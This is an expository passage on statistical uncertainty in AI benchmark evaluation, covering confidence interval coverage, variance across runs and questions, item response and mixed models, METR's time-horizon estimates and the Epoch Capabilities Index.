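Bowyer and colleagues drew the probabilities of the four outcomes (including correct non-flags) from a uniform distribution over all possible combinations. Their Bayesian intervals, which used the same distribution as a prior, contained the true value about as often as stated. Bootstrap intervals contained it less often than stated on small datasets, and in their summary the researchers rate the delta method as unreliable there too.

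### Average and worst-case coverage

In all these experiments, the Bayesian methods had an advantage, because their priors were the distributions that produced the true rates. In the single-model case, both were uniform. A 95% credible interval $I(X)$ contains 95% of the posterior probability for every possible dataset $X$. If the true rates really come from the prior, then

$$P(\theta \in I(X)) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\theta \in I(X) \mid X)\bigr] = 0.95$$

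for tests of any size. The good Bayesian result therefore follows from the design, apart from any errors in the code or the numerical approximation. It is not evidence that the method works when the prior is wrong. The poor coverage of the normal intervals is a real finding, since nothing in the design forces it.

Let $C(\theta)$ be an interval's coverage when the true rate is $\theta$. A simulation that draws $\theta$ uniformly from 0 to 1 estimates the average of $C(\theta)$, and a high average can conceal rates at which the interval nearly always misses the true rate. Worst-case coverage is the lowest value of $C(\theta)$ across all rates. For a test of 20 questions, we can calculate both the average and the worst case without simulation by adding binomial probabilities.

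| Method | Average over uniform rates | Rate 0.95 | Rate 0.99 | Rate 0.999 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85% | 64% | 18% | 2% | near 0% |
| Wilson | 95% | 92% | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95% | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | at least 95% |

The Bayesian interval never contains the true accuracy of a system that is right 99.9% of the time. After a perfect score it runs from 0.839 to 0.9988, because it leaves out the top 2.5% of the posterior, and after any lower score its upper limit is lower. This matters little to someone who needs only a lower limit on accuracy, but it matters more to someone asking whether the system could be as reliable as its developer promises. Bowyer and colleagues also tried highest-density intervals, which keep the most probable values instead of cutting both ends equally. After a perfect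 score, such an interval runs from 0.867 to 1.

The Wilson interval contains the true rate least often when that rate is just above 0.991. A system with that rate makes at least one mistake in about 16% of tests, and a single mistake puts the interval's upper limit below the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested true rates drawn from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, which centres on 0.5, and from Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), which centre on about 0.83 and 0.17. The Bayesian method still assumed a uniform prior. Its intervals were too wide on small tests, but this largely disappeared as the tests grew. Its coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval. The results were similar when they fixed the true rate at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, with 3,000 datasets for each.

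For paired comparisons with fixed rates, the Bayesian and normal methods had very similar coverage when the two models were equally good. The Bayesian method was more robust when one model was 3 or 8 points better.

These checks show that the Bayesian method can work even when its prior isn't exactly right. But they don't cover the success rates where it does worst, since a Beta(100, 20) distribution has almost no probability above 0.92 and the highest fixed rate was 0.95. The checks therefore leave out systems that fail less than 1% of the time, which are often the ones developers care about most.

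The right way to average coverage also depends on which systems people test. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* simulated three attempts per configuration using the success rates from its agent evaluations, many of them close to 0 or 1. The normal interval had only 25% coverage, compared with about 95% for Wilson's.

Arawjo also compared methods by their worst-case coverage across many simulated scenarios, and recommended Wilson's interval for a single pass rate on a small test. Bootstrap intervals contained the truth too rarely in nearly every scenario. None of the bootstrap intervals reached the stated coverage for paired right-or-wrong answers, even with 100 questions. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100 items.

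Average coverage is a reasonable basis for choosing a method if the average reflects the systems being tested. For a decision about one very reliable system, Clopper and Pearson's guarantee is worth the extra width.

### From simulated tests to real ones

A simulation tests the interval procedure under a measurement model the researcher specifies. The single-model experiments use the binomial model. If a real test does not fit that model, the intervals' coverage on that test can differ from the simulated figure even if the simulation has no errors.

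*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) reports that scores from repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. If the variance of a score is twice the binomial value, a large-sample 95% interval calculated from the binomial variance contains the true score only about 83% of the time. Simulations that generate binomial data leave out the extra variation, so they cannot reveal this problem.

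Arawjo made the data more realistic by drawing random subsets of real benchmark results. The score on the full set serves as the known truth, and the subsets keep the real spread of scores. The subsets are random samples of the full benchmark, but nobody draws a benchmark's questions at random from everything that users will ask. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that test prompts are generally not a random sample from the distribution of interest, which varies with the use case.

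Suppose a benchmark is slightly easier than real use, so that its scores are one standard error too high on average. A 95% interval then contains the success rate in real use about 83% of the time. With four times as many questions of the same kind, the standard error halves, the same bias equals two standard errors, and coverage falls to about 48%. A simulation that draws its questions from the right population would show 95% coverage in both cases.

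## Statistical models fitted to real benchmark results

A tester with real results has to estimate how much questions differ in difficulty and how consistently a system answers them, whereas a researcher running a simulation sets both. In February 2026, NIST published an analysis of this kind, covering 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, compares three ways of calculating intervals from the GPQA-Diamond results.

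### Three intervals for the same score

The usual method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's second method averages several runs per question and uses different variances for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The third method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates the systems' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates. The usual method's interval was much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but the second method gave narrower intervals and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

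For example, suppose a system has an accuracy of 80% on questions like the 200 in a benchmark. Its success rate varies from question to question with a variance of 0.12, and its answers to the same question vary from run to run with an average variance of 0.04. These add up to 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. With $R$ runs per question, the standard errors are

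$$SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.04/R}{200}}, \qquad SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04/R}{200}}.$$

| Runs per question | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 0.45 points |
| No limit | 2.4 points | 0 |

The usual method gives a standard error of 2.8 points with one run and 2.5 points when the tester averages ten runs. Both figures are right for generalized accuracy, but for benchmark accuracy they are too large by factors of 2 and 5.6, respectively, because they include the differences between questions. Running 400 questions once would take a fifth as many answers as running 200 questions ten times, and would reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy to 2.0 points.

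A tester can estimate the two variances from as few as two runs. If a system gets $k_i$ of its $R$ runs right on question $i$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the shares $k_i/R$ across the $n$ questions, then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i k_i(R-k_i)}{nR(R-1)}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = s^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{R}.$$

Zhou applied these formulas to the 99 programming problems. For the median model, 74% of the variance was between problems, almost the same as the 75% in the example. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Zhou also simulated data with the variances of three of the models. The interval that pools all runs as independent trials contained the generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time. Resampling the problems, and then the runs within each problem, raised this to about 95%. With these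 resampled intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

The variances also show how many runs to buy. If a new question costs $c_q$ and a run costs $c_r$, the most precise use of a fixed budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_r}}.$$

In the example, a question that costs as much as 100 runs makes about six runs per question the best choice.

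Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated runs of the same question. NIST's summary describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task is to solve word problems about small tables of data, and the other is to judge whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their accuracy varied more between table questions. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of a generalized accuracy estimate less on the table task than on the logic task.

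### Item response models and mixed models

NIST's third method needs a formula for the chance that a given system answers a given question correctly. In an item response model, this chance depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets out versions for language models. The simplest is the Rasch model. With ability $\theta_m$ and difficulty $b_i$, it says that

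$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a 50% chance and about 1.39 for 80%. A system with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 35% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The difference in log-odds between two systems is the same on every question, because the difficulty cancels out.

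A two-parameter version multiplies the ability by a number for each question, so that some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a third parameter, for guessing. On a question with four options, even the weakest system should be right about a quarter of the time, so the lowest probability of a correct answer is 0.25 instead of 0.

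A mixed model treats question difficulties as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread instead of estimating, say, 200 separate difficulties for 200 questions. The abilities can be fixed unknowns or draws from a distribution of their own. A logistic mixed model of this kind is a Rasch model with randomly drawn questions. The assumed distribution also describes questions that are not on the test, so the tester can get generalized accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties. For benchmark accuracy, the average covers only the questions in the benchmark.

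Assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates across questions can narrow the interval for accuracy. Suppose a system's log-odds of success are normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the tester has done enough runs to know the success rate on each of $n$ questions exactly. Most of these rates are close to 0 or 1, and their average has a variance of $0.175/n$. A tester who assumes the normal distribution can instead estimate the mean log-odds, with a variance of $25/n$, and convert it to an accuracy. A small change in the mean log-odds changes the accuracy by 0.075 times as much, so the accuracy estimate has a variance of $0.075^2 \times 25/n$, or $0.141/n$. This makes the interval about 10% narrower.

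The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumption about how question difficulty is distributed. If the questions are a random sample, the simple average is unbiased for any distribution of difficulty, but the mixed model can be wrong if the distribution has two peaks or a long tail. NIST says that mixed models give similar accuracy estimates with less uncertainty when they are well specified.

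*The Masked Advantage* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to questions asked in different languages, states two further assumptions. The first is unidimensionality, meaning that a single ability accounts for a system's results. A system that is strong in physics and weak in chemistry violates this assumption, and its estimated ability then depends on how many questions come from each subject. The second is local independence, meaning that once we know the ability and the difficulties, one answer does not help predict another. Questions about a shared passage usually violate this assumption unless the model includes an effect for the passage.

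### HiBayES and evaluations with few tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has developed mixed models for nested evaluation data. In *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain, such as coding or reasoning. One reason to use such models is that evaluations can be too expensive to run many times. A single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, according to the institute's *HiBayES* announcement, so a tester may have only ten or twenty results in each category.

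Partial pooling is a compromise between analysing each category separately, which ignores information from the others, and merging them all, which hides real differences. It treats the categories' success rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for categories with little data.

Suppose success rates across categories follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which is Beta(12, 3). If a system gets 5 of 10 tasks right in one category, partial pooling works as if the tester had seen 15 more tasks with 12 successes. The pooled estimate is 17/25, or 68%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The 10 tasks alone would give 50%, with a standard error of 16 points. After 50 successes in 100 tasks, the pooled estimate would be 54%, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that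 this category is harder.

The gain depends on how similar the categories are. If the standard deviation between them were only 1.6 points, the category with 5 successes in 10 would get an estimate of 79.5%, and the tester could easily overlook a real weakness. With few categories, the data provide little information about this spread, so the estimates depend heavily on its prior.

One of Luettgau and colleagues' examples shows how this could go wrong. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%, a difference of about 1.8 in log-odds. But their prior gave a 95% probability to a standard deviation between domains of less than 0.2. The thousands of answers outweighed this prior, but a handful in each domain would not have. They recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model, to check whether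 the results look plausible.

The same example shows that a hierarchical model can change the estimand. The average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most were to reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall estimate midway between the two domains. That estimate is better if coding and reasoning should count equally, but it isn't a more accurate estimate of the average over all questions.

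Luettgau and colleagues also tested four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multi-step tasks for AI assistants, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, the models always succeeded or always failed. The beta-binomial model allows for this by drawing a separate success rate for each task from a Beta distribution, then using that rate to draw the results of the task's runs. Bowyer and colleagues drew a success rate for each passage in the same way in their simulations. If two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the variance of the share of successes in ten runs is 5.5 times what it would be under a binomial model.

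The main question was whether more reasoning effort improves results. The best evidence is the estimated effects of effort, which were clearly positive for OpenAI's o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, and for o1 on all but the hard tasks. Luettgau and colleagues take it as evidence that effort matters that a beta-binomial model with reasoning effort fitted better than a binomial model without it. This is weaker evidence, because the better fit could come from using a beta-binomial distribution rather than from including effort.

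One of HiBayES's rules treats two systems as equivalent when one credible interval lies entirely inside the other, which is unsafe with few tasks. Suppose one system gets 1,600 of 2,000 tasks right and another gets 8 of 10. With a uniform prior, the first interval is about 0.78 to 0.82 and the second is about 0.48 to 0.94. The second interval contains the first only because it is based on 10 tasks, and the second system could be much better or much worse than the first.

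*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three other methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, changing the amount of data shifted the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning a quarter as much as it shifted the cluster bootstrap's. This stability is useful, but it is not evidence of accuracy, because a strong prior would also keep the estimates stable.

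### Runs, questions and people

Comparing AI with people adds another sample, the people tested. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game into a benchmark with 37 questions from 11 cases. An AI grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 3, and the overall score also rewards solving the case early. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.10 and GPT-4.1 1.45, while five students at University College London averaged 1.43.

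The overall score varied between complete runs with a standard deviation of 0.08. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, which gives a standard error of $0.89/\sqrt{37}$, or 0.15. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the uncertainty of a single run as a measure of performance on questions like these is

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.17.$$

Adding the two slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the differences between question scores already include some variation between runs. But the calculation also treats the 37 questions as independent, although they come from only 11 cases. If scores within a case had a correlation of 0.3, for instance, the standard error for questions would be about 0.19 instead of 0.15.

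Leelawat and Griffin then placed each model on a normal curve fitted to the five students' scores and used the bootstrap to see how much its percentile depended on each sample.

| What they resampled | 95% interval for GPT-5's percentile | 95% interval for GPT-4.1's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| People | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

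The best estimates were the 98th percentile for GPT-5 and the 53rd for GPT-4.1. The interval for GPT-4.1 is wide because many people score near the average, where a small change in the curve changes the percentile a lot. More runs would hardly improve either estimate, but testing more people would.

Even the 98th percentile is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the mean and spread estimated from five scores were exact. Student's $t$ distribution allows for the uncertainty in both, and gives about a 92% chance that another student from the same population would score below 2.10. This estimate still assumes that human scores are normally distributed, and it applies only to computer science undergraduates.

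For AI agents, another source of variation is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted logistic mixed models with effects for tasks, models and scaffolds, which they describe as Rasch models with random questions and several facets. They measure reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks but only $n_a$ scaffolds, it cannot exceed

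$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model} \times \text{scaffold}}/n_a}.$$

The second variance measures how much some models benefit from particular scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, the limit is 0.67. The nine benchmarks from one public leaderboard had only two or three scaffolds each, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, were already reliable.

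### Checking whether the model fits

Luettgau and colleagues list several computational checks, such as whether separate runs of the fitting algorithm give the same answer. These checks show whether the software has solved the equations, but a badly chosen model can pass all of them.

A more informative check is to simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. For example, if a system passes 60% of its runs and every problem is equally hard, it should pass or fail all five runs on only about 9% of problems. Zhou's average of 80% rules out a model that treats every problem as equally hard. Luettgau and colleagues mention this kind of check but instead compare statistical models by their estimated accuracy on new data.

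*HoF-Bench* (2026) gives an example of such a comparison. In this benchmark, AI analyzers search repeatedly for real software vulnerabilities that other AI systems discovered. For each statistical model, the table gives the estimated sum of log probabilities for results that were not used to fit it. Scores closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Statistical model | Predictive score | Gap to the best | Standard error of the gap |
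|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch, beta-binomial | −1769.1 | | |
| Two-parameter, beta-binomial | −1774.7 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Two-parameter, binomial | −1879.5 | 110.4 | 21.1 |
| Rasch, binomial | −1924.1 | 155.0 | 21.4 |

Replacing the binomial with the beta-binomial, which allows for extra variation, greatly improved the predictions. The two-parameter model beat the Rasch model by 45 points when both used the binomial, but had no advantage when both used the beta-binomial. The additional parameter had probably been compensating for variation that the binomial leaves out, which is a reason to compare more than two candidate models.

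Buran and Čadek also found that the beta-binomial fitted much better on a mathematics competition and a set of agent tasks. Switching to it hardly changed the ranking of the agents (the correlation was at least 0.995). But the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, so a correct ranking is weak evidence that the intervals are right.

The beta-binomial model in *HoF-Bench* in effect gives each pair of analyzer and vulnerability its own success rate, so the extra variation it captures may come partly from some analyzers being better or worse at particular vulnerabilities. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* models such strengths and weaknesses directly by placing systems and questions in a shared space and adjusting the chance of success according to the distance between them.

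NIST's mixed model also helps find problems in the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels supplied by the question writers. Either different questions are hard for language models and for people, or the labels are unreliable. Very high difficulty estimates can also identify individual questions to check for errors, such as a wrong answer key.

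### Whether the questions are a random sample

A statistical model can fit every answer in a benchmark and still be wrong about other questions. Estimating generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across a wider population of questions, requires the benchmark's questions to be a random sample from that population, or at least to behave like one. NIST defines the population as questions similar to those in the benchmark, but there is no list of such questions to sample from.

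The way developers build benchmarks gives little support to the assumption that questions are randomly sampled. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 27.0% used convenience sampling (taking whatever questions were available) and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. The review mentions a mathematics exam taken without calculators, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A system's accuracy on such problems may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers, no matter how many exam questions the tester uses.

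GPQA-Diamond is also a selected set of questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so at best it represents questions that would pass the same filter. NIST found that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, so generalized accuracy also depends on the share of chemistry in the hypothetical question population.

Zhou used the most recent problems on a programming website. Zhou says that they are a complete set from one period, not a random draw from a wider population, and calls that population an idealization. Predicting one half of such a benchmark from the other cannot test the assumption of random sampling, because both halves were selected in the same way. A better test would be to collect new questions by the same rules and see whether the scores differ by more than the intervals allow. Even then, the result would apply only to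 questions collected that way.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they chose their problems and, if the sample was not random, to discuss how far their conclusions generalize. When the questions do not plausibly represent any larger population, a tester can still report accuracy on the benchmark itself, which requires no assumption about how the questions were chosen.

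The bias from a selected sample can be large even when the selection is mild. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated samples of AI responses in which those that a participant had rejected were about twice as likely to be included. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. The study connects this to a 2018 result by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who showed that the error of a sample average is

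$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population that is sampled, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between an outcome and being in the sample. In the simulation, $\rho$ had a magnitude of only 0.029 when the sample contained 5% of the responses. If 80% of the responses in a population are good, $\sigma$ is 0.4, and a correlation of that size shifts the sample average by about 5 percentage points. For a sample of 500 from 10,000 responses, the usual standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval would miss the true rate most of the time.

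## Capability scales and rankings built from many tests

A benchmark stops separating the best systems once they pass nearly all of it, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Evaluators therefore combine many tests into a single scale. The non-profit METR expresses ability as the length of the tasks a system can complete. The research group Epoch AI places results from many benchmarks on one index, and the website Arena rates models from users' votes. The uncertainty intervals around these estimates depend on assumptions about how a system's ability affects its results.

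### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. AI agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long a system can work alone.

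The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

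$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The chance of success is 50% when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, so $h$ and $\beta$ determine both horizons.

METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the logistic curve each time. The spread of the refitted horizons reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks and attempts are in the data. The procedure treats the human completion times as exact and the logistic curve as correct.

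### A small time-horizon fit

Suppose a suite has ten tasks of each of four lengths, and two systems attempt every task once.

| Human time | Passes by system A | Passes by system B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

System A's results are symmetric around 2 hours, which is halfway between 1 and 4 hours on a logarithmic scale, so its 50% horizon is 2 hours. The best-fitting slope is 1.09, and the 80% horizon is 34 minutes. To get a 95% interval, we can keep every $h$ for which some slope fits nearly as well as the best curve, meaning that its log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. The interval runs from 54 minutes to 4.4 hours, a factor of about 2.2 in each direction.

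The best estimate for system B is 29 hours, longer than any task in the suite, with an interval from 12 to about 16,000 hours. The interval is this wide because B's results cover only the top of the curve. A steep curve through them drops below 50% soon after 16 hours, but 40 attempts are too few to rule out a shallow curve, with 95% success at 15 minutes and 87% at 16 hours, that would not reach 50% for thousands of hours.

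If we assume B has the same slope as A, the estimate becomes 36 hours and the interval shrinks to between 14 and 115 hours. Nearly all of this extra precision comes from that assumption. If B's true slope is different, the narrower interval may be centered too high or too low.

METR's estimates show the same widening for the strongest system:

| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
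|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The first four rows come from the task suite that METR (2026) released in January, before it corrected a fitting error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite has few very long tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

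### The slope and shape of the curve

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems sometimes fail them. Even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon for a strong system. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The fitting error that METR corrected that month had an effect similar to that of short-task failures, because it penalized steep slopes.

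METR also tried eleven other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR concluded that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside its intervals, which are very wide.

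Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found larger discrepancies for some older systems. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success are a straight-line function of the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with an item response model, in which a flexible curve converts human time to difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI system, so a small improvement can raise the estimated horizon a lot. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

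The new curve substantially changed the horizons of several systems in the 2-to-15-minute range, and moved some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals. Resampling the tasks could not have revealed this, because every refit used a straight line. On held-out task families, Nguyen and Fithian's models scored better on average than a straight-line model on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy.

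Repeated attempts by one system at the same task had the same result more often than they would have if they were independent. Given the fitted success rates, about 60% of the sets of independent attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. METR's bootstrap allows for this correlation by resampling whole tasks.

After a change of scale, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates nearly match the horizons from the straight-line model. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

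### The choice of tasks and the human times

In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The bootstrap simulates another draw from the old distribution, so its intervals do not account for such a change.

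A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of its high scores on a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* criticises the original suite on similar grounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four hours. The logistic curve smoothed over this drop and gave a horizon of 59 minutes. The article objects to drawing broad conclusions about AI progress from 14 tasks.

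The human times are uncertain as well. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty and found that it widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human task times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the task times by the same factor shifts every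 horizon by the same factor and leaves the trend unchanged.

METR's defence is similar. In a note for METR on the method's limits (2026), one of the original paper's main authors says that METR's error bars should be taken literally, and that Opus 4.5's true horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author stands by the long-run trend because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. A colleague objected that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

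Even a precise horizon applies only to tasks like those in the suite. When METR used the method on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at work inside AI companies, where 80% success corresponded to tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Naam extrapolates horizons from METR's data that are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, because METR times people new to a project, while a company's researchers know their own code.

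*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but a single time horizon covering both coding and research judgment would depend on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains.

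### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses an item response model, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. In its basic form, the expected score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting all the scores together puts systems on one scale even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other systems connect them.

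Suppose system A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and system B scores 50% on a hard one, while system C scores 60% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. With a slope of 0.1 per index point on both benchmarks, C's scores imply that the hard benchmark is 17.9 points more difficult. A is then 13.9 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and B is 17.9 points above it, so B leads by 4 points despite its lower score.

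This comparison assumes that one ability explains all of C's results. If C is unusually weak in the hard benchmark's subject and would otherwise have scored 30% there, the difference in difficulty is only 12.5 points, and A leads B by 1.3. Asking the three systems more questions of the same kinds would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. With many connecting systems, individual weaknesses may average out, unless most of those systems share them.

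An analyst can calculate intervals for the index by resampling the benchmarks and refitting the model. This shows how much the index depends on individual benchmarks, but it treats them as independent draws from a larger collection of tests. If half the benchmarks measure coding, a system that is unusually good at coding will get a high index, and most of its resampled indices will be high too.

Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between the two scales. Epoch's scale can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside quantity such as human time, but this makes the index harder to interpret. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave all predicted scores unchanged, so the size of a point on the index is set by convention.

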